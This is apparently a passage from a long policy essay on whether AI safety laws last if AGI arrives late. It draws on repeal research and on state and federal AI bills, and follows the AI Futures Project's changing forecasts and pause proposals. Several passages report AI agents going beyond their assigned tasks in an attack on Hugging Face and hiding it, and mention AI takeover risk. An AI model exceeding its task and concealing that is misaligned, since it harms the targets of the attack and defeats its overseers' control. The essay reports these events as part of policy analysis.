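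A program is also more likely to end when the Congress that inherits it has a different partisan makeup from the one that created it. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found that a law's chance of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs it. They also found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only one party supported, regardless of how many votes it received. An AI law signed in 2027 would therefore be at greatest risk of repeal around 2037, which might be just when people need it if AGI arrives late.

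Broad initial support isn't enough to make a law last, though. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Opponents then falsely claimed that every retiree would pay an extra $800 a year. Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year later.

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* compares reforms that lasted with ones that didn't. According to Brown University's summary of his argument, lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups around a policy. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the end of the board that had protected them from competition, so opponents could not regain control of it. The 1986 tax reform simplified the tax code but did not change how Congress passes tax bills, and lobbyists soon got new loopholes.

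Many reforms last only in part. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes Patashnik's mixed verdict on changes to government purchasing. New technology vendors supported the changes, but the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress still had more to gain from finding a scandal than from rewarding sensible risks. An AI regulator could easily have the same problem.

### Who would defend an AI safety law?

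The Watson Institute (2020) describes a checklist by Patashnik and R. Kent Weaver of warning signs that a policy won't last. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that one bad sign is when a policy spreads its benefits thinly and concentrates its costs on a few groups. An AI safety law fits this description closely, because it makes everyone slightly safer while a handful of rich companies pay for it. The benefit is also hard to see, since nobody can point to a disaster that the law prevented.

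Some safety laws survive because they create businesses that depend on them. The outside evaluators that Illinois requires, or the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, could become such businesses. After a few years, they would have staff, customers and a good reason to lobby against repeal.

But auditors might defend the audits without defending their quality. Bullock points out that in Illinois the AI company pays its own auditor, so auditors may compete to give their customers the least trouble. A law could then last for decades because lenient auditors profited from it and wanted to keep it. If auditors were paid from a common fund and assigned by a public agency, they would have the same interest in keeping the law but less reason to be lenient.

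Laws also last longer when companies have made investments that they can't easily reverse. SB 53 has little of this protection because it costs so little to follow. If California repealed it, a large developer would lose nothing by closing its reporting channel and publishing less. A company that had built a secure data center to meet a legal standard might want to keep the standard, if only so that its competitors had to build one too. A measure that is cheap to comply with during a long wait for AGI can therefore have few defenders, though companies also have less reason to attack it.

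### What supporters and opponents argued

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), in October 2023. The order put the "highest urgency" on governing AI and cited the speed of progress. Most of the harms in its opening section, such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and job loss, were already familiar. The order also dealt with models that might help people make weapons or might evade human control, but the opening section didn't predict when AGI would arrive.

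President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Holland & Knight's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) counts 78 Biden orders and actions that he revoked at once, beginning with several on diversity. A White House fact sheet published three days later, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), objected to "onerous and unnecessary government control" and harm to innovation, but didn't mention a failed forecast. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) notes that later administrations can easily change executive orders. Trump would probably have revoked Biden's whatever Biden had written about AI's future.

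Some of the executive order survived its revocation. The Commerce Department's testing office continued under a new name. The order's compute threshold also inspired those in the state bills, according to CSIS, so it now helps determine which companies California regulates.

California's SB 1047 relied more on future dangers, and its findings included the risk that later AI systems might help people create weapons of mass destruction. CSIS notes that the bill put duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and that one of its most controversial provisions required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that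 California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he wasn't dismissing the danger as distant.

Dean Ball opposed the bill partly because of timing. He explains in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that he suspected AI would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks, but wasn't confident enough about when, or in what form, to support a law. He promised to reconsider if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and correct their own mistakes. OpenAI released o1, which could do this, the month of the veto, and a year later Ball supported SB 53.

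A demonstrated AI ability persuaded Ball when a forecast hadn't. He still expected systems that would transform society to arrive between 2029 and 2035, with a lot of uncertainty. His main worry was that regulation is hard to change once passed, and he wrote that SB 1047's compute thresholds were out of date before Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 has a compute threshold too, so the evidence of danger and SB 53's lighter duties must have done more to change his mind than better drafting. A reader of his essay replied that waiting also limits later choices, because AI politics may have become too bitter to pass a wise policy by the time everyone knows which one it is.

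The advisers Newsom appointed after the veto argued for disclosure rules on the grounds of uncertainty, and SB 53 largely followed their approach. New York's RAISE Act aims to keep powerful models secure and prevent malicious use, according to CSIS. Its first version required outside evaluations, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law.

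### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can also override state laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and allowing limits on federal funds for states with burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace state rules. The Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill each included some kind of override, but none had become law by early December.

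Supporters of overriding state laws mostly argue that 50 sets of rules would burden companies and slow America down in its competition with China. That argument would apply whether AGI was 2 years away or 20. The lawmakers behind the Great American AI Act had different motives. Bullock reports that Jay Obernolte had long wanted to override state laws, whereas Lori Trahan came to support the bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

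The most effective opposition to federal bills that override state AI laws may come from people who aren't thinking about AGI. Bullock expects the Great American AI Act would have overridden a Texas law against developing AI that impersonates a child in sexual conversations, and perhaps many state laws on children's use of chatbots. Child safety groups therefore opposed it alongside people worried about catastrophe. He thinks many of them would drop their opposition if the bill replaced only state laws on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act is closer to that narrower approach, so it may be a better bill but also leave fewer people defending the state safety laws.

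### Did arguments from imminence do worse?

The table gives the main public reasons on each side.

| Measure | Supporters' reasons | Opponents' reasons | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Present harms, fast progress, security | Burden on innovation, government control | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Catastrophic misuse of future models | Wrong models covered; timing and nature of the threat uncertain | Vetoed September 2024 |
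| SB 53 | Severe risks, but too little evidence for stricter rules | State rules hinder innovation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Security and malicious use | State rules hinder innovation; outside evaluations too heavy | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Override of state laws | Conflicting rules, competition with China | Loss of state protections, including for children | Not enacted |

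None of these official cases depended on AGI arriving by a particular year, though some people who supported them expected it soon. They therefore can't show whether a law does worse when its sponsors argue that AGI is near. The closest thing to a government official citing a failed forecast was David Sacks's attack on "Doomer narratives" in August 2025, which came after the revocation and the end of the proposed ten-year ban.

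Even a perfect correlation would prove little with only four safety measures. Suppose the sponsors of two had argued that AGI was imminent, and only those two measures failed. If the argument made no difference, this would still happen by chance one time in six. The measures that failed also differed from the others in more obvious ways. One was an executive order facing a hostile new president, and the other was the bill with the heaviest requirements. SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months, less time than Biden's order lasted.

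### Urgency helps a law pass and may help kill it

Older laws suggest that a law justified by urgency could be harder to defend later. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates banks, after the 2008 financial crisis. Patashnik and Zelizer predicted that because the law came out of a crisis, opponents would find it easier to call it unnecessary once the stock market was booming. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave work to unemployed young men in the 1930s, ended after the Second World War drew them into military service and war work. In 2021, during the Covid pandemic, Congress expanded payments to parents, then let the expansion expire nine months later.

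An AI law passed because of Mythos could have the same problem. If by 2034 programmers have fixed the flaws that Mythos could find, and any student can run a stronger model, the law's opponents will say it was a response to a scare in 2026. A law passed because AGI was expected in 2028 would be even easier to attack.

Yet legislators may not act without a scare. Scheffler calls this sort of problem an "enactment-entrenchment tradeoff", meaning that what helps a law pass can make it less likely to last. An example with invented numbers shows how the arrival date affects the choice. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing if its sponsors argue calmly and a 50% chance if they say AGI is close, but that the urgent argument raises the yearly chance of repeal from 1% to 5%. The chance that the law exists when AGI arrives is then:

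| Argument | AGI 2 years after the vote | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calm | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| Urgent | 45% | 30% | 23% |

The urgent argument is better if AGI arrives within about 12 years. If making that argument raised the yearly chance of repeal to 10%, the cutoff would fall to about five years. Someone who expects AGI late should therefore care more about how a law's sponsors justify it, even if the text stays the same. The example leaves out the damage to the credibility of the people who made the urgent argument, which would also hurt their next bill.

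### An emergency law that never went away

Some emergency laws last too long. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, to let the government direct industry toward military needs. Congress let the wage and price controls lapse in 1953, the year the fighting stopped, but has renewed other parts of the act dozens of times. Presidents have since used it for purposes nobody debated in 1950. In 2022 Biden invoked it for baby formula and heat pumps, and his 2023 executive order used it to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models.

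Those uses may have been sensible. The danger is that after Congress gives a president a power for one emergency, later presidents will use it for others. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export control powers that, as Bullock notes, Congress never designed for advanced AI.

The act's expiry dates haven't prevented this, because renewing a familiar law is easier than working out what would happen without it. An AI slowdown law could follow the same course if AGI didn't arrive until 2040. Each Congress would inherit the law from the last, the original reason for it would fade, and a president might eventually use it against a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

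### Lasting without freezing

Sponsors can justify the law with something that has already happened, such as the July 2026 breakout. If its statement of purpose depends on AGI arriving by 2030, opponents can start a repeal campaign when that date passes without AGI.

Early benefits also help a law last. Medicare was running within a year of passing, and retirees quickly became its defenders. Some of the Affordable Care Act's main benefits took three or four years to arrive, while its opponents could point to the costs immediately. An AI law could produce useful warnings for hospitals and power companies in its first year, which would give it supporters who have no opinion about AGI.

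Supporters also have to keep repairing a law after it passes. The Social Security Act of 1935, which created public pensions, began collecting taxes in 1937 but wasn't due to pay regular retirement benefits until 1942. Congress helped save the program by moving the first payments up to 1940 and covering more people in 1939, then strengthening it again in 1950. If an AI law delegated updates to an agency, the agency could make some of these repairs without a new vote.

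The fate of the Defense Production Act's wage controls suggests giving an expiry date only to a law's strongest powers. If Congress had to renew the authority to halt training separately from incident reporting, opponents could defeat it without ending the rest of the law, and a president couldn't keep it just because the reporting was popular.

Federal law should also leave room for states to act if Congress doesn't. Bullock worried that the Great American AI Act might lock in a good but inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely, since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. ARI would let federal law override state law only where the federal rules are mandatory and enforceable, and would have courts resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. To prepare for a long wait for AGI, Congress could also have the override end if the federal agency went two years without funding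 or failed to complete a required update. California and New York could then enforce their own rules again.

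## How the scenario authors changed their proposals as their dates moved

Legislators may have to defend a safety law after the forecast behind it has changed. The AI Futures Project has already had this problem with its own proposals, because in 2025 it moved its AGI forecast later, and in 2026 it moved it earlier again. Over those two years, its members went from asking for transparency to asking for a pause. If they want a pause only because they expect AGI very soon, people who expect it in the 2030s have little reason to join them.

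### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They use "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. By November, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives some of the reasons the dates moved. Lifland first moved his date later in July 2025, after the team corrected its forecasting model and evidence emerged that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He moved it again in November because of early results from a new model. Part of the delay therefore came from better modeling rather than slower AI progress.

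The project published that post in January 2026 because several newspapers had misreported the change. The Guardian and others compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, which made the delay look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Some papers also mistook Lifland's later dates for Kokotajlo's, since the project's website showed Lifland's settings by default. The project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo had also made a much larger shift during 2020, when his median fell from about 2050 to about 2030.

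By April 2026 the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of programming tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, this second change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

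In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways of forecasting the same milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them about 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the extra speed had to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

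After combining the methods and adding their own judgment, the three authors had median dates for the milestone of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). They estimated that AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so he gave a 10% chance that the milestone was more than 44 years away, even if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

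In November, METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by then. All the authors now expected an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The forecast that Ord divided by presidential term, which has a median of 2030, matches Kokotajlo's view in January 2026 and is now out of date.

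*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the November forecast. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but thinks people are reading too much into them. METR measured how much AI is speeding up AI research. It didn't show that an automated researcher would soon produce AI that beats experts at everything else. That may require data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect. If Tadepalli is right, AI could take over AI research in 2027 and AGI could still arrive in the 2030s. A slowdown triggered by automated research would then begin long before the danger it was designed for.

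Mowshowitz (2026) reports other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many skeptics haven't changed their minds.

### What Plan A would do

Kokotajlo called for more openness from AI companies when he left OpenAI in 2024, and transparency was still the main theme of the article he and his colleagues wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor in November 2025. The AI Futures Project published its first full policy program, Plan A, on July 9, 2026. The *AI 2040* announcement describes it as the least bad plan its authors know of. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't stepped in.

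According to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the scenario, the plan starts with each country declaring its AI computing clusters. The whole world then temporarily pauses new training runs, and inspectors check that the clusters are only running existing models. Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments take control of the chip supply. Astral Codex Ten argues that this part is easy, because only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of them. The governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. Finding the chips that people already own is slightly harder, but most are in giant data centers.

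After long negotiations, companies start training again under a rule called total research transparency. They publish their algorithms and training methods and give outsiders access to their models, but data centers that serve customers stay private. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "beating heart" of the plan. Each government can see what the other's companies are doing, and researchers anywhere can spot a dangerous practice. The rule also helps companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so no single project gets an overwhelming lead.

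This is close to the reverse of a lab lockdown, and it makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. If one side left the deal in 2035, both would have the best algorithms in the world and strong reasons to use them immediately. The plan therefore lets each government destroy the computing clusters the other has built since the deal, for example with a kill switch. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

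If the governments signed the deal in 2028, it would have to last about 12 years. Assuming, for illustration, a 5% chance of collapse each year, the deal would have a 46% chance of failing before 2040. If the yearly chance were 1%, that would fall to 11%. An agreement meant to gain ten years needs to be much more stable than one meant to gain two. The threat of destruction is supposed to provide that stability.

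### Objections to Plan A

The most detailed political objection came from a reader who commented on the announcement. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI much as safety researchers do, and will treat AI and relations with China as a single problem. The reader doubts this and thinks the scenario omits a more likely outcome, in which the government takes over the AI companies. Candidates in the scenario try out increasingly dramatic ideas while campaigning. A takeover would be the most dramatic and the easiest to explain, and the Defense Production Act might provide the legal power.

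This criticism is fair, and the gap is surprising because the same team's *AI 2027* had the President use that act against five AI companies. But the AI Futures Project didn't treat Plan A as finished. The day after the launch, it published a list of suggestions for further work on the plan.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised two other objections. One was that a slowdown gives up useful inventions and weakens the best available answer to falling birth rates and slow productivity growth. The authors can reply that the economy would still grow very fast under their slowdown. A footnote in the scenario has world GDP growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. But that figure comes from their own economic model and assumes AI far more capable than today's. If AI advances much more slowly than they expect, there will be no such growth to offset the losses from the restrictions.

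The other objection was that Plan A says too little about what happens if AI's ability to improve itself stalls. This gap matters more to anyone who expects AGI late. The ban on runaway intelligence explosions would do little harm if none were possible. But total research transparency would still apply every year, and a company that had to publish its methods would have less reason to spend billions developing them. Both governments would also be paying for inspectors and kill switches they didn't need.

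The waiting rule in the August paper on pacing American companies mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict companies much unless AI is improving quickly, whereas total research transparency is about as burdensome when AI is improving slowly.

### From a treaty to a pause at home

That paper appeared less than four weeks after Plan A. In Plan A, the international deal comes before any serious regulation at home. In the paper, the AI Futures Project wrote that it may be better to start with American regulation instead and extend it abroad. The group wrote the paper in "the better part of a week."

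They argued that an American slowdown would slow China too, and that if China kept racing, the United States could speed up again before it lost its lead. But an international agreement could gain years or even decades, far more than the United States could gain alone.

Kokotajlo presented a simpler version at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30. The hearing was mainly about the attack on Hugging Face. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during a security test and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

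In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He repeated his earlier request for far more transparency, complaining that METR could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it, and he suggested something like 10%. The rest could go to customers and safety research. He didn't mention a treaty in the five-minute statement.

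According to Liu, Senator Joni Ernst said that China wouldn't pause if America did, while Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which censors the internet so strictly would let AI agents operate unchecked. The chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their AI does. Liability works fairly well if AGI is a long way off, because a company pays nothing until something goes wrong. It works less well against a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

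After the November forecast, the project's requests became more urgent. Lifland and colleagues wrote that, ideally, an industry-wide pause would be followed by an international agreement. As a first step, Lifland (2026) proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips depends on this, because a company could otherwise break the rules on computers that nobody was watching. The program still includes the transparency that Kokotajlo asked for in 2024, now as the foundation for a slowdown.

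Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, then proposed that no more than 15% of computing power go to improving AI from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They say governments should use the year to agree on Plan A or on Plan S, the project's name for the much stricter treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted. The August paper would have left 5% for improving AI and Kokotajlo's testimony suggested 10%, so the team hasn't settled on a number.

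By December 1, the proposed order of steps was explicit. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for a deal. American companies would start again only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety will take. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, more than America's lead could allow.

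### Did the dates change the agenda?

The table lists the project's median dates for AGI beside its proposals. The July 2026 dates are the January forecasts minus a year and a half, which is how much earlier the April update moved them.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Transparency (Kokotajlo's op-ed with Dean Ball) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | None; *AI 2027* was a forecast |
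| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Transparency, audits and government expertise |
| July 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Plan A |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | American slowdown; team split on starting at once |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the team | Same | Pause as soon as possible, then a treaty |

Later forecasts alone can't explain why the proposals changed. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when he proposed his mildest measures. He and his colleagues proposed their strongest at a time when they thought AGI was roughly as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2027. Plan A, which would hold superintelligence back for ten years, came out after the forecasts had started getting earlier again.

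The later dates may have made Plan A easier to write, though. The authors said in July 2026 that they had spent most of their time on it for the past year, so they started around mid-2025, while their dates were slipping. The good ending of *AI 2027* had left only months to solve the safety problem. If superintelligence isn't due until 2030, diplomats have time to negotiate. The authors don't give this as a reason. They say they tried forecasting first and then planning, and that such projects take a lot of time, which is probably the main reason a full program appeared in 2026 and not in 2024.

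Politics also changed, and people ask for more when they think they might get it. In October 2024, just after the veto of SB 1047, disclosure rules were about as much as anyone could hope for. By mid-2026 Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, according to Axios, and AI company employees had published their letter about pacing. The letter came too late to influence Plan A, but it directly prompted the August paper. By December even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was suggesting that companies agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they think this would help, but that companies could game it.

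New evidence of danger explains some of the later steps. Kokotajlo used the Hugging Face attack throughout his testimony as proof that AI agents will knowingly go beyond their assigned tasks and try to hide it. The attack can hardly explain Plan A, which the team had spent the previous year writing.

The dates seem to have mattered most for when to start slowing down. In August the team was split over starting an aggressive slowdown at once, partly because its members disagreed about how near the Automated Coder was. In November their forecasts shortened sharply, and they called for a pause. They wrote that if AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, pausing or substantially slowing down is "incredibly urgent." Their August reasoning implied this change. On the invented payoffs in the earlier worked example, an immediate slowdown was the better choice if the chance of AGI in 2 years instead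 of 10 was above about 79%. The team's 35–65% covers only the period before 2028, so some members may well put the chance for the full two years above 79%.

By the same reasoning, if METR's estimate turns out to be wrong and the forecast for the Automated Coder moves back to 2032, some members should go back to thinking that an immediate slowdown is neutral or only slightly good. They would still have no reason to drop transparency, audited reports of computing use or preparations for a treaty, since they supported similar measures when their dates were later.

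### People who started from other forecasts or other proposals

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* but from the start expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its partners expected. The project's two original models had medians of 2027 and 2028, so tripling the wait from April 2025 would give roughly 2031 to 2034. Among other things, FutureSearch argued that companies might care more about commercial success than about the race to AGI. OpenAI, the most likely basis for the company in the story, had been talking more about revenue from consumers.

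So far, events haven't supported that argument. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. AI that can program turned out to be both commercially successful and the next step toward automating AI research, so companies didn't have to choose between the two. FutureSearch's date could still be right, because AI hasn't reached the milestone it forecast, but the August estimate of 70–90% of the scenario's pace is much faster than one-third.

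If customer demand eventually shifts computing power away from research, companies will already be doing some of what Kokotajlo asked the Senate to require, and a cap on research computing would restrict them very little. This makes the cap a better choice than a complete pause for people who share FutureSearch's view, because a pause would stop companies' research no matter how much they were selling.

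In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected AGI at almost the same date as Kokotajlo, but he wanted a secret government project and had no faith in a safety treaty with China. Kokotajlo asked for openness, and two years later his team proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would both publish their research. The two men disagree about whether inspectors could detect cheating in time and whether the threat of losing its computers would deter a country from cheating. If AGI arrives later, engineers would have longer to build and test the inspection tools, which supports Kokotajlo's position, but countries would also have more years in which to cheat.
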